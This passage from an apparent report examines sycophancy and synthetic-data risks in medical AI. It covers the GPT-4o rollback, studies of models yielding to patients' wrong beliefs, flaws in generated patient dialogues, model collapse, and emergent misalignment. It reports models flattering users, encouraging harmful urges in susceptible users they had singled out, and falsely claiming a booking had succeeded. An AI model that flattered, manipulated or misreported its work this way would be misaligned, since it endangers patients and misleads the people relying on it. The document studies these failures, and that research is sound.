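OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer post three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the details. In ChatGPT's reinforcement learning, the reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

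Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't give the weights of the signals in either post or report on a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from them.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and it had no pre-launch test that measured it. The company launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

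The trial with users was a poor check on this change. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies and how much people use the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should score well on them whether its answers have become more accurate or only more flattering. ResidencyRL's developers had the same problem when they tested their agent with the same judge they had used to train it.

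The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

### The reply about stopping medication

In the best-known health-related exchange, a user told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and going on a "spiritual awakening journey". According to CNN (2025), the user said the bot answered, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Gerken traces the account to Reddit in the BBC report *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* and adds that OpenAI declined to comment on it.

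Both outlets present the exchange as the user's own account. Neither says what the medication was, whether the person had stopped taking it or what happened afterwards. The reply does fit OpenAI's general description of the update as validating doubts, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a risk to mental health, but neither post mentions a patient who came to harm.

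### How approval can outweigh a correct answer

Suppose the woman with swollen lips consults an assistant late in the evening. She believes she has an allergy and wants to go to bed. The assistant could tell her to stop taking lisinopril and go to an emergency department, or it could say that this sounds like a mild allergy and an antihistamine should help. She would probably give the second reply a thumbs-up and the first a thumbs-down.

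The reward might combine a score for correctness with the approval that a reward model predicts. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the totals are:

| Reply | Correctness | Predicted approval | Reward with approval at 30% | Reward with approval at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an emergency department | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Take an antihistamine | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Training favours the correct reply when approval counts for 30% of the reward, but the dangerous one when approval counts for 50%, although the correctness scores are the same. With only these two attempts, GRPO would reinforce the dangerous reply at 50% as strongly as the correct one at 30%, even though the dangerous reply leads by a smaller margin.

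The timing of the rating makes this worse. The woman rates the reassuring reply before she can know whether the swelling will spread. If she gets the correct reply and follows it, she leaves for the hospital and may never rate it.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Researchers had warned of this problem before the update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used approval from simulated users as the training reward. The team repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on conversations the users had marked as especially good or bad. In the therapy-like chats, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them to act on it. The model learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds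 of training.

The team then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Some descriptions implied that the person was gullible, which made these users easy to identify, but the result also held without such hints.

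Average approval would not reveal such a change. If the share of thumbs-up rose from 20% to 90% among the susceptible 2% of users and stayed the same among everyone else, overall approval would rise by 1.4 percentage points, and the developer would see a slightly more popular model. Standard sycophancy tests did not reveal the change either, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as before training.

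Williams and colleagues also used a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm but did not reliably prevent it. In the therapy-like chats, filtering removed many of the bad examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. When the assistant had to book tickets with a faulty tool, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce harm in the therapy-like chats but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved.

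The experiment shows that a small minority of users who reward such advice can be enough for a model to learn to give it. It cannot show how many real people would reward it, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to approve of it. There is no evidence that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users, although OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases.

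### Obeying illogical requests about drugs

A model can also comply with an illogical request without any pressure from the user. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to write persuasive letters telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic version instead, even though the two are the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so they had the information needed to identify the request as illogical.

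GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. The most resistant model, Llama3-70B, complied with more than half. When the prompt allowed the models to refuse and reminded them to recall how the drugs were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained why.

The team also fine-tuned two smaller models on 300 examples, with refusals written by larger models. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini refused 12 of 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. Afterward, it refused all 100 and gave the correct reason in 79.

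But the fine-tuned models also refused some reasonable requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20, and Llama3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. That seems generous, since half of the requests were based on real drug safety recalls, and refusing to pass on a genuine warning can also hurt patients.

Chen and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences taught the models to put helpfulness before logic. Their experiment does not test this, since it included no models without such training. Writing a misleading letter on request is also somewhat different from flattering a patient. All five models tested are now old.

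### Measurements from 2026

Three newer studies put models under pressure from simulated users. Their headline rates differ enormously:

| Study | What the user does | What counts as giving in | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Patient Is Always Right?* | Repeats a wrong self-diagnosis in three messages | Ranking that diagnosis first | 23.2% |
| *MedPRESS* | Argues for an unsafe belief in four further messages | Supporting the belief, even with caveats | 5.9% before the pressure, 75.7% at the end |
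| *Why LLMs Give In* | Challenges a correct answer once | Abandoning the answer for the user's false claim | 7.0% |

Results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, varied greatly with the design of the test. In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), it gave up only 0.41% of its correct answers, but in *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026), 34.9% of its replies supported the unsafe belief. The users in *MedPRESS* are much more persistent, and their last message demands agreement. *Why LLMs Give In* also used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, so the model graded itself, though its verdicts agreed closely with people's on a sample of 480.

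Joy and Farhan found that models gave in most often when users played down their symptoms and resisted seeking care, which is when agreeing leads to under-triage. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the share of unsafe replies from about 58% to 43.9%, a much smaller improvement than Chen and colleagues got with their prompts. Chen and colleagues' reminder named the kind of fact the model needed, whereas a general instruction leaves the model to work out what the user has got wrong.

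*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. Its simulated patients gave all their symptoms at the start and added no medical facts later, so new evidence could not justify a change of diagnosis. Some patients insisted that they had a disease the researchers had invented. Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, moved the invented disease to the top of its list of diagnoses in half of those conversations. MedGemma-27B, its medically trained relative, did so in 26.2% of them and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

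Those last two models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did best overall, and ordinary users are likely to use them because both companies offer them free. But when the patient's belief was a plausible alternative to the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. On the cases based on exam questions, each model's diagnostic accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points.

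Even when patients only expressed doubt and did not name a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations on average. Some of these changes reflect instability rather than sycophancy. When the patient asked a neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna still dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses in which it had the highest confidence.

Patients' emotions can have a similar effect. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) tested chatbots on unruptured brain aneurysms. When patients sounded anxious, the chatbots' recommendations mostly moved away from what a team of specialists had agreed.

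These studies show that sycophancy persists in medical conversations. None of them compares the same model before and after training on users' ratings, so they cannot show how much of the sycophancy was caused by user feedback.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users liked the model in trials. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions.

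For a later update, which its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October 2025, OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. These clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of models' answers and advised on the approach, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence on the chatbot, but not flattery about a physical illness.

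Clinicians found that in deliberately difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o about severe mental illness, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional dependence. OpenAI reported these figures itself, as relative reductions without the underlying rates. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's hired labellers agreed on which reply was better.

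The same post shows why a small trial with users is unlikely to reveal harm to vulnerable people. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven people in the first group and 15 in the second. Among the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025, the groups would contain about 350,000 and 750,000 people.

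### What users and doctors can see

Users know things that a doctor can't learn from a transcript. The woman with swollen lips knows how quickly the swelling is growing, whether she understood the advice and whether she can get to a hospital. But she usually can't tell whether the advice is correct. A doctor who ranks replies, as Zhongjing's annotators did, can notice that the assistant never asked about her medicines.

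A user may also want something that conflicts with treatment. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026) gives the example of a patient who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. A chatbot may take the fear seriously, list unlikely ways the infection could have happened and offer soothing words. The patient may well be grateful, but a clinician would try to let the patient discover that the feared outcome does not occur.

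Users are also easier to manipulate than hired raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When it talks with a user, it can learn which kinds of flattery work on which kinds of people.

When they rate a reply, neither the user nor the doctor knows what will happen to the patient. Manoranjan and colleagues recount a case from The New York Times. Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, came to believe from an AI's replies that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. The AI had misdescribed a study by two doctors, and Riley still refused the treatment after they contradicted the AI. He changed his mind too late and died of the cancer. He would probably have rated the AI's replies highly while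 he still believed them.

OpenAI said after the rollback that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help when users notice that bad advice caused them trouble. But if the woman's swelling went down overnight, she would still be satisfied with the advice to go to bed, and if the swelling had closed her airway, she might not be alive to rate it. To reward the right reply, a developer would have to find out whether she went to hospital, what the doctors there diagnosed and how she was a few days later.

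## What generated patients and dialogues leave out

Most of the systems described so far learned from model-written patients and conversations. Several research teams have examined such material before anyone trained on it. A single generated dialogue usually reads well, but its faults are easier to see alongside hundreds of others from the same source or alongside conversations between people.

### Three starting points for a dialogue

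NoteChat and SynDial, two research systems, start from a clinical note, which is a doctor's summary of a visit, and generate a conversation that could have led to it. This ties the dialogue to a real case, but the note contains only what the doctor asked about and thought worth recording. If the doctor forgot to ask about allergies, the doctor in the generated dialogue probably won't ask either.

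Developers can also generate dialogues from a table of symptoms. *MedChat* (Ruhland, Bahcivan et al., 2026) uses this approach to train a history-taking assistant that runs on a clinic's own computers. The team took 10,080 samples, each pairing a disease with a set of symptoms, from three public datasets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model turned each sample into a conversation, and the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. A row in such a table may link pneumonia with cough and fever, but it doesn't give the date the cough began or the patient's medicines, so the larger model had to make up the rest.

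The team then deleted every reply from the simulated doctor that contained no question, to remove fillers such as "I see." This rule would also delete urgent advice such as "Call an ambulance now." That would matter more for a system that advises patients than for MedChat, which only takes a history and leaves advice to clinicians. The paper describes no check of the dialogues' medical content. One medical professional read 100 generated responses and found them coherent and appropriate, but Ruhland and colleagues do not count this as clinical validation.

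In the third method, two agents play the doctor and the patient, as in AMIE, so the doctor has to ask for the facts. But either agent can depart from its instructions, and the other will then respond to the mistake.

### Forty patients, all women

Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, used an even simpler method, a single prompt. They asked four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 4.5, to write consultations about ten plastic surgery procedures, changing only the name of the procedure in the prompt. Three clinically trained raters, who did not know which model wrote each transcript, scored all 40 from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Nearly every average was above 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.00 for both medical accuracy and realism.

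All 40 generated patients were women. None was under 25 or over 65, and the name Maria came up ten times, although the prompt had asked for a detailed demographic profile.

Three of the ten procedures were breast operations, so some imbalance was expected. But the other seven included hand, nose and eyelid surgery. Even if only one in five patients for those seven were men, the chance of 28 women in a row would be about 1 in 500.

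Under their criteria, the raters had no reason to mark any transcript down for this, since a 40-year-old woman named Maria is a realistic patient. A developer could check every dialogue, discard all the faulty ones and still have no men and nobody aged 70. Finding such gaps requires counting patient characteristics across the whole set, and someone has to think of which ones to count. Sex and age are easy to think of. A developer might not think to count how many of the heart attack patients have nausea and fatigue instead of crushing chest pain, but a set with only the textbook symptoms would be just as lopsided.

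### Patients drawn from a census

One remedy is to have a program choose the patient's traits and let the model fill in the story, as ResidencyRL's developers did. *Synthetic patient and interview transcript creator* (Warner, LeDue and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this for psychiatric intake interviews, drawing each patient's age, ethnicity, disabilities and family status from Canadian statistics. In a sample of 1,000 generated patients, none of these traits differed significantly from the regional population.

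This mainly confirms that the sampling program worked, since the team had given it the right proportions. The team lacked reliable figures for psychiatric conditions, so the program assigned conditions at random from a list that ChatGPT drafted and the researchers corrected. The set therefore resembles British Columbia in age and ethnicity, but not necessarily in who has which illness. The model still repeated itself in the parts it wrote freely, especially about patients' work, past relationships and ways of relaxing.

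Two copies of Llama 3.3 then conducted the interviews, working through 47 points from a question bank. Ten of 100 interviews failed because the interviewer stopped too early or never signaled the end. In others, an agent printed its private reasoning along with its reply. Warner and colleagues count 79 transcripts as compliant, which suggests about 11 had this second fault. A program can detect both faults, and the team says it would exclude such transcripts from a finished dataset. The team had no automatic check for invented facts or contradictions, and reviewed the content only by looking informally at several transcripts.

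### Dialogues about preparing for a colonoscopy

Content errors are easier to count when a single document contains the right answers. Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a hospital's patient instructions as that document in *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*. Five models each wrote 250 dialogues of three to seven questions, playing both the patient and a coach who had the full instructions. Medically trained raters reviewed 50 dialogues from each of four models.

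OpenAI's o3 did best, with 93.5% of its answers correct, but only 76% of its dialogues were free of errors. Mistral Large, the weakest model, got 68.1% of its answers right and completed 18% of its dialogues without an error. The most common error was leaving something out, such as the need to bring a driver or to stop drinking two hours before the procedure. Of o3's 17 errors, 11 were harmful, meaning they could ruin the preparation, break a rule about medicines or fasting, or lead to a cancelled procedure.

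The medically trained raters gave the same verdict on 82% of answers. DeepSeek-R1, the best of four judge models, agreed with the experts on 86.1% of 252 answers. The paper's figures imply that only about 40 of those answers were wrong, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 84%. DeepSeek-R1 caught 58% of the errors, and the experts had accepted 44% of the answers it flagged. It was sometimes right to flag those answers. In one case, the coach had described Tylenol as an NSAID, which it isn't, and the experts had accepted the error as harmless.

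The share of whole dialogues that DeepSeek-R1 judged error-free was within four percentage points of the human raters' share for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, and 13 points below it for o3. But DeepSeek-R1 judged 60% of Mistral Large's dialogues error-free, while the human raters judged only 18% error-free. A developer who used DeepSeek-R1 to select Mistral Large's good dialogues would have kept many dialogues with errors.

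### Patients who write too much and recover too soon

The patient's side of a dialogue can be unrealistic even if it contains no medical errors. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared simulated patients with depression to human patients. They extracted profiles from existing conversations and used seven models to simulate the same patients under two frameworks, making 14 combinations. The human patients were actors or crowd workers, because recordings of real therapy are private.

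Real people wrote about 18 words per message, while the simulated patients wrote between 64 and 319. More than 40% of the people were still stuck on their problem throughout the first 16 turns, but the simulated patients began to move on by about the third. Between 30% and 50% of the people's messages at any point were emotionally neutral, while the simulated patients wrote almost no neutral messages after their first. If an agent practised on such patients, they would improve quickly whatever it said.

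The simulated patients also used a wider vocabulary than people did, and their vocabulary range varied less from patient to patient. By this comparison, varied wording can be a sign that text was generated, though Warner and colleagues had treated it as a sign of quality. Using a larger model didn't reliably help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came closer to the human conversations than gpt-oss-120b under both frameworks.

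Hoang and colleagues checked the benchmark's ranking of simulators by asking 20 mental health professionals to choose the more realistic conversation in each simulated pair. The majority choice matched the benchmark in 92% of comparisons, but the study compared only simulators at least four places apart in the ranking.

A weakness of this design is that the simulated patients talked to a model, and a wordy counsellor may draw out wordy answers. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving ten models the exact questions clinicians asked in 21 acted interviews about breathing problems. The actors averaged 12.9 words per answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, at 11.8 and 13.2, so models don't always give long answers. But several averaged around 40 words, and Mixtral averaged 89.7.

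All ten models also used fewer interjections such as "um" than the actors, and their answers stayed closer in meaning to the question. A patient asked about a cough may add that her brother has tuberculosis, but an agent gets no practice in noticing such remarks if its generated patients answer only the question. An automatic classifier rated 69.3% of the actors' answers as emotionally neutral. The models' share was 18.3 percentage points lower on average, with more answers rated as showing fear, disgust or sadness.

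The questions are fixed, so the clinician's next question never depends on what the model has just said, and the test cannot show how a conversation would have gone wrong. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues did not compare their measures with clinicians' opinions. Actors may also speak more clearly than patients.

### What happens when the patient is vague

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these differences affect the diagnosis, using 300 cases and seven open models in the role of doctor. In one condition, the simulated patients were clear and cooperative. In the other, each had two of six communication problems, including poor memory, limited medical vocabulary, anxiety, rambling and reluctance to admit something embarrassing.

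Every model did worse with the difficult patients. Qwen-2.5-72B, the most accurate, fell from 84.5% correct diagnoses to 69.2%, and Mistral-7B, the least accurate, fell from 58.0% to 33.5%. The conversations were 34% to 55% longer, so the models asked more questions, but not enough to make up for the patients' poorer answers. Medical fine-tuning made little difference. BioMistral-7B lost 22.4 points, compared with 24.5 for the general-purpose Mistral-7B.

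In 43.6% of the failures, the patient's digressions led the model to pursue the wrong disease. In another 38.2%, the model never clarified an everyday phrase such as "sugar problems". All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may perform better. The size of the drop also depends on how difficult the team made its patients, and a single communication problem caused a drop of only 9.7 points.

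Filtering simulated patients for accuracy removes some of their realism. VeriSim's patients can be vague and forgetful, but they rarely make the mistakes that real patients do, because the software rejects medical claims that do not fit the patient's record. A simulated patient who takes a drug for high blood pressure may call it "my blood pressure pill" but not "my diabetes pill", though a real patient could easily make that mistake. Mansouri and colleagues cite research that patients sometimes recall events that never happened, but their check is designed to keep simulated patients from doing so.

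Patients' vocabulary alone can have a large effect on a tool's accuracy. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, built simulated patients from health records to test a tool that recommends antidepressants. When patients used precise clinical terms, the tool's first choice of medical concept was right 81.9% of the time. This fell to 47.6% for patients with limited health literacy, who might mention "my morning pill for my nerves".

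Those patients had about eight medical facts each, while a typical record in the source data had nearly 99. The team defends the smaller number by noting that an outpatient visit usually deals with five to seven matters. That is reasonable, but a doctor has to find those matters in the full record, and here a program had already done most of the selecting.

### How much a filter can remove

Developers often generate more dialogues than they need and use a second model to discard the bad ones. Suppose 5% of the dialogues contain an error and the filter catches 80% of those, leaving errors in about 1% of the original set. In a set the size of MedChat's, that would be about 100 dialogues instead of 500, and a second filter that caught 80% of the remaining errors would leave about 20.

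This calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch any error. Now suppose that two of the five percentage points come from something both models get wrong. For example, both might accept enalapril as a safe replacement for lisinopril in the woman with swollen lips. The filter catches almost none of those errors and 80% of the others:

| | Before filtering | After one filter | After two filters |
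|---|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spot | 5% wrong | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Shared blind spot behind two fifths of the errors | 5% wrong | 2.6% | 2.1% |

The errors that remain are also harder to offset with correct examples. If the generator occasionally gets a dose wrong, the set will still contain many dialogues with the right dose. But if it always recommends enalapril, every dialogue about this reaction will contain the error and pass the filter.

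In practice the catch rate also depends on which model wrote the text. Kaumenova and colleagues replaced every answer that DeepSeek-R1 judged to be wrong with advice to contact the clinic, then counted the errors that were left:

| Model that wrote the answers | Wrong answers, before and after | Share removed | Harmful answers, before and after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 80 → 27 | 66% | 33 → 11 | 67% |
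| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 → 29 | 44% | 30 → 18 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 → 15 | 35% | 9 → 8 | 11% |
| o3 | 15 → 12 | 20% | 10 → 9 | 10% |

The filter removed a smaller share of the errors made by better generators. A strong model probably makes few obvious mistakes, so those it does make are hard for another model to spot. The two best models gave only 9 and 10 harmful answers, so their percentages are rough. Still, a developer who had tested the filter on Mistral's answers would have expected it to remove about two thirds of o3's harmful answers, but it removed one in ten.

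### Checks that do not depend on the generator's knowledge

Checking a simulated patient's responses against the patient's record can catch invented facts, even when the same model writes and checks the text. Without any check, VeriSim's simulated patients invented symptoms in 24.2% of their responses. A prompting-only check reduced this to 17.8%, and one that compared each claim with the patient's record and a medical terminology database reduced it to 6.7%. Although the same Llama model wrote and checked the responses, it found 90% of the fabrications in a set of 200 claims labelled by experts. Having a reference to check against evidently mattered more than using a different model.

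But a record doesn't show whether the doctor's advice is right. It also offers little independence if a model invented it, as with ResidencyRL's case files.

Clinical guidelines and drug references can be used to check the advice. A drug reference would expose the enalapril error even if every model involved made the same mistake. But a document helps only if the checker applies it correctly. DeepSeek-R1 had the complete colonoscopy instructions in its prompt and still missed 42% of the errors. Some of the errors it missed concerned timing or reasoning, but Kaumenova and colleagues found no clear pattern among them. Guidelines also rarely settle what to do for a patient with several illnesses.

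Clinicians can recognise a patient who doesn't behave like the ones they have met, and they may know of exceptions that a guideline leaves out, but small errors can still get past human reviewers. Shawon and colleagues tested this by changing 292 facts slightly, for example from "hypertension" to "prehypertension". Two reviewers, a nurse and a psychology graduate, then judged whether the simulated patients had stated their medical facts correctly. Their agreement was 0.73 for all the facts but only 0.30 for the altered ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that fall is a statistical effect, because the measure drops when most items belong in one category. Judging from the paper's other figures, both reviewers accepted about 10% of the altered facts and they disagreed about another 24%, though doctors might have done better.

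Using a model from another company is the easiest of these checks, and it should at least reduce judges' tendency to favour answers from their own model family. It doesn't guarantee independent errors, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. In Shawon and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 played the patients and Claude Opus 4.6, from a different company, was the judge, but the judge's agreement with the reviewers on the altered facts was only 0.24. DeepSeek-R1 also came from a different company than any of the models whose colonoscopy answers it filtered.

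None of these studies measured how often models from different companies make the same medical mistake, so there is no general figure for the calculation above. A developer can estimate a filter's catch rate by planting errors, as Shawon and colleagues did, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of error the developer thought to plant.

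## Training on false or recycled clinical text

Errors and gaps in generated dialogues matter only if training passes them on to the finished model. Some researchers have trained models on clinical text written by earlier models to see what went missing. Others have trained models on advice they knew to be false to see how far the damage spread. None used doctor-patient consultations, so the results may not fully apply to medical dialogue agents.

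### Four generations of recycled notes

Models trained on other models' output can produce less varied text with each round, which researchers call model collapse. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, measured this effect in clinical notes and reports. They fine-tuned a base model on real notes and had it write a new set. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model only on the generated notes and had it write the next set, repeating this for four generations. Because every generation started from the same base model, the loss of variety must come from the text, not from accumulated training.

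Most of the experiments with text used GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. These are the results for a collection of 790 hospital notes:

| Generation | Distinct words | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (real notes) | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
| 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

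Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely ones. By generation 4, perplexity had reached 787, so the model had largely lost the ability to predict what a real doctor would write.

The medical terms declined before the general vocabulary did. After one generation, the notes had lost 29% of their medical terms but only 4% of their distinct words, so a developer who skimmed them might not have noticed the loss.

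The losses were greater with 216,307 chest X-ray reports. The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and 95% of the last generation's reports followed one narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample the team examined. In a separate experiment on hospital discharge instructions, advice about medicines, follow-up appointments and warning signs fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words.

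Two physicians also corrected 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which model generation had produced each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and about 88% of the text from the last two models. The first model was evidently already poor, so the experiment shows how quickly a weak system gets worse but provides less evidence about a strong one.

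### False confidence

He and colleagues found that the models got better at predicting their own text as they got worse at predicting real notes. In a run with 5,000 X-ray reports per generation, the last model could predict almost every word of its own reports (perplexity 1.08) but did far worse on real ones (211.5). A developer who tested it only on generated reports would have concluded that it was nearly perfect. ResidencyRL's developers took a milder form of this risk in their first comparison, which tested the agent on new cases from the generator used in training.

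False confidence is most dangerous when a model reports that nothing is wrong. In another experiment, successive generations of a model wrote reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Every generation used the same real images, but each new one learned from the previous one's reports. The share of reports that wrongly stated "no acute findings" rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. These percentages seem to include reports on healthy patients, so the rate among seriously ill patients was probably higher. The model's average detection rate for five serious findings fell from 80% to 8%.

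Some of the figures from this experiment conflict. The last model reportedly found a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in 95.2% of the images and also called 95.2% of them normal. The software may have counted the phrase "no pneumothorax" as a finding of pneumothorax.

A larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, failed differently when the team repeated the procedure on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. The vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456, but the added words were mostly irrelevant to medicine, and terms that distinguish the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Judged only by the number of distinct words, the notes would have seemed to be improving. The team had set Qwen to avoid repeating itself when generating text, which may explain part of the vocabulary growth.

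### How a rare condition disappears

Suppose a condition appears in one of every 1,000 real notes, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new ones. The chance that none of them mentions the condition is

0.999^1000 = 37%

The next model then trains on notes that never mention the condition. It may still know the condition's name from its original training, but the notes don't train it to use that name, and nothing in a closed loop can restore the condition to the notes. If the condition instead appears in three notes by chance, the next model learns that it is three times as common as it is.

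The chance of losing the condition rises to 53% after two rounds, 63% after three and 69% after four. In the runs that still have it after four rounds, it appears in about three notes per 1,000 on average. The average across many runs therefore stays at one in 1,000, although hardly any single run has that frequency.

Chance cannot be the whole explanation, because then more data would have helped. He and colleagues also increased the number of generated reports from 10,000 to 25,000 over the four generations. Samples of that size would almost never miss a one-in-1,000 condition by chance. Yet the last model used only 84 different words, and its perplexity on real reports was 346.6, worse than with 5,000 reports per generation.

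The way models choose words may be part of the cause. The team set GPT-2 to favour likely words and to choose only from the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. If a common finding has a 99.9% chance of appearing at some point in a report and a rare one has a 0.1% chance, this rule excludes the rare finding, which then disappears in the first round however many reports the model writes. Developers commonly use such settings because they make text more coherent.

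### What real data and filtering prevented

He and colleagues tried adding real reports to each generation's training set. They also tested a filter that kept the three quarters of generated reports most similar to real ones and, among the real reports, favoured the unusual ones. These are the results after four generations:

| Training set | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
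| Generated reports only | 211.5 | 62 |
| Generated reports only, growing to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with the filter | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | – |
| 75% real | 6.2 | – |

The model trained on real reports alone had a perplexity of about 5.4, so replacing a quarter of the generated reports with real ones prevented nearly all of the decline in how well the model predicted real text. But the model's own writing still lacked variety. With 25% real data it used even fewer distinct words than with none, and the filter raised the number only to 93, compared with a starting vocabulary of several thousand (the paper gives both 6,025 and 3,611). A developer can therefore rely on a modest share of real notes to train a model that understands them, but not one that generates varied patients.

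This filter selected reports by their resemblance to real ones, not by checking for errors as some dialogue filters do, so a fluent report with a wrong diagnosis could pass.

Developers of medical dialogue agents rarely create a closed loop, in which a model trains only on its own output. AMIE came closest, but its training also included real transcripts, and its developers generated dialogues from a fixed list of conditions, so no condition on the list could disappear from the training data.

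However, a list of diseases does not ensure that the dialogues include unusual forms of each disease. AMIE's developers generated two dialogues per batch for each less common condition. If one patient in ten has an unusual first symptom, there is an 81% chance that neither dialogue will include it, even if the model generates the symptom at that rate.

Basing generated text on real patients does not fully prevent collapse either. In the experiment on discharge instructions, the model received a real patient's diagnoses and medicines every time, yet by the last generation it mentioned 69% fewer of the medicines. The X-ray model was given real images but still stopped reporting what they showed. Both models learned to write from generated text alone, which is a harsher test than AMIE's mixture of training data.

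### Bad medical advice and unrelated questions

While recycling removes information from the training text, false advice adds harmful content whose effects can extend well beyond medicine. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found the same effect after training models on bad advice. The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of single question-and-answer pairs, then asked them 44 test questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm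 or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

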